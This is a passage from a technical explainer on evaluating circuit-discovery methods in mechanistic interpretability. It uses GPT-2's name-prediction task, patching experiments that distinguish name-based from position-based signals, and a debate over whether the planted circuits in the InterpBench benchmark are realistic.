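One planted network is too few to show how common such reversals are. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the benchmark ablates GPT-2 with values from another sentence, which favours methods that do the same. Still, these results give no reason to assume that a circuit with a better CMD is closer to the true one. None of the combined or resampled entries has a score for the planted circuit, so we can't tell from their gains whether agreement helps to find the true mechanism.

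### An intervention that separates two explanations

If two explanations survive all these checks, the analyst needs an intervention for which they predict different results. For the earlier sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", two analysts might agree that certain heads send a signal that stops GPT-2 from answering "John", but disagree about whether the signal carries a name ("avoid John") or a position ("avoid the second name").

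The explanations predict the same answer for every sentence of this kind, because avoiding the repeated name and avoiding its position come to the same thing. New sentences therefore can't separate them. But the analysts can take the signal from another sentence and patch it into this one:

| Sentence that supplies the signal | Answer if the signal carries a name | Answer if it carries a position |
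|---|---|---|
| Mary and John went, Mary gave | John | John |
| John and Mary went, John gave | Mary | John |
| John and Mary went, Mary gave | John | Mary |

In the second row, the repeated name is John and it comes first. If the signal means "avoid John", the model will still answer "Mary". If it means "avoid the first name", the model will avoid Mary and answer "John". The third row also separates the explanations, but the first doesn't. An analyst who only patched between sentences with the names in the same order would see both explanations pass every time.

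Patching may also greatly weaken the preference for "Mary" without reversing it. The signal may then carry both kinds of information, in which case each analyst has found part of the mechanism.

Before trying this on GPT-2, the analysts could practise on the InterpBench network for the naming task. In the circuit that Gupta and colleagues planted there, the last head receives the name to suppress, so the patches should give the answers in the middle column. If they don't, the analysts should fix the patching first.

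Méloux and colleagues point out that running too few such tests may leave several explanations that still fit the results, while running too many means that measuring each result accurately takes a lot of work. Writing out the predictions first, as in the table, lets the analyst skip every test for which the explanations predict the same result.

### Are planted mechanisms too artificial?

A method's record on planted circuits may be weak evidence of how well it works on learned ones, because people design planted circuits to be tidy and there is no reason to expect training to produce similar ones.

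Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic their networks were by comparing them with Tracr's networks and ordinary trained ones on the same tasks. They ran ACDC on all three kinds, ablated everything it left out of the circuit, and measured accuracy. Their networks' results correlated better with the ordinary networks' results than Tracr's did. For one task, they also compared weights and found that their network's were distributed much like an ordinary network's.

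They concede that their networks are very small and that each performs only one task. They argue that this makes the benchmark a minimum requirement, since a method that can't find the right circuit in a small, simple network won't find it in a large one.

The reply is reasonable but has an exception. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, perhaps because they had trained the networks to pass every test perfectly. The small gradients may be why plain attribution patching did badly. A method can therefore fail on planted circuits because of how researchers planted them, and still work elsewhere.

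Success on one ordinary network doesn't guarantee success on another either. On the naming task, one shared-task entry that traces whole paths through the network had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2, among the best results, but 0.57 for Qwen, not far from the 0.72 for random scores.

Agreement between methods could look more reliable on Gupta and colleagues' networks than it would on a language model. The extra penalty in their training stops parts outside the circuit from affecting the output, so there should be no backup components outside it that could take over. This removes one of the main reasons why methods miss the same components in GPT-2. A better test would build two separate routes to the same answer into a network and check whether methods that agree on one route also find the other.
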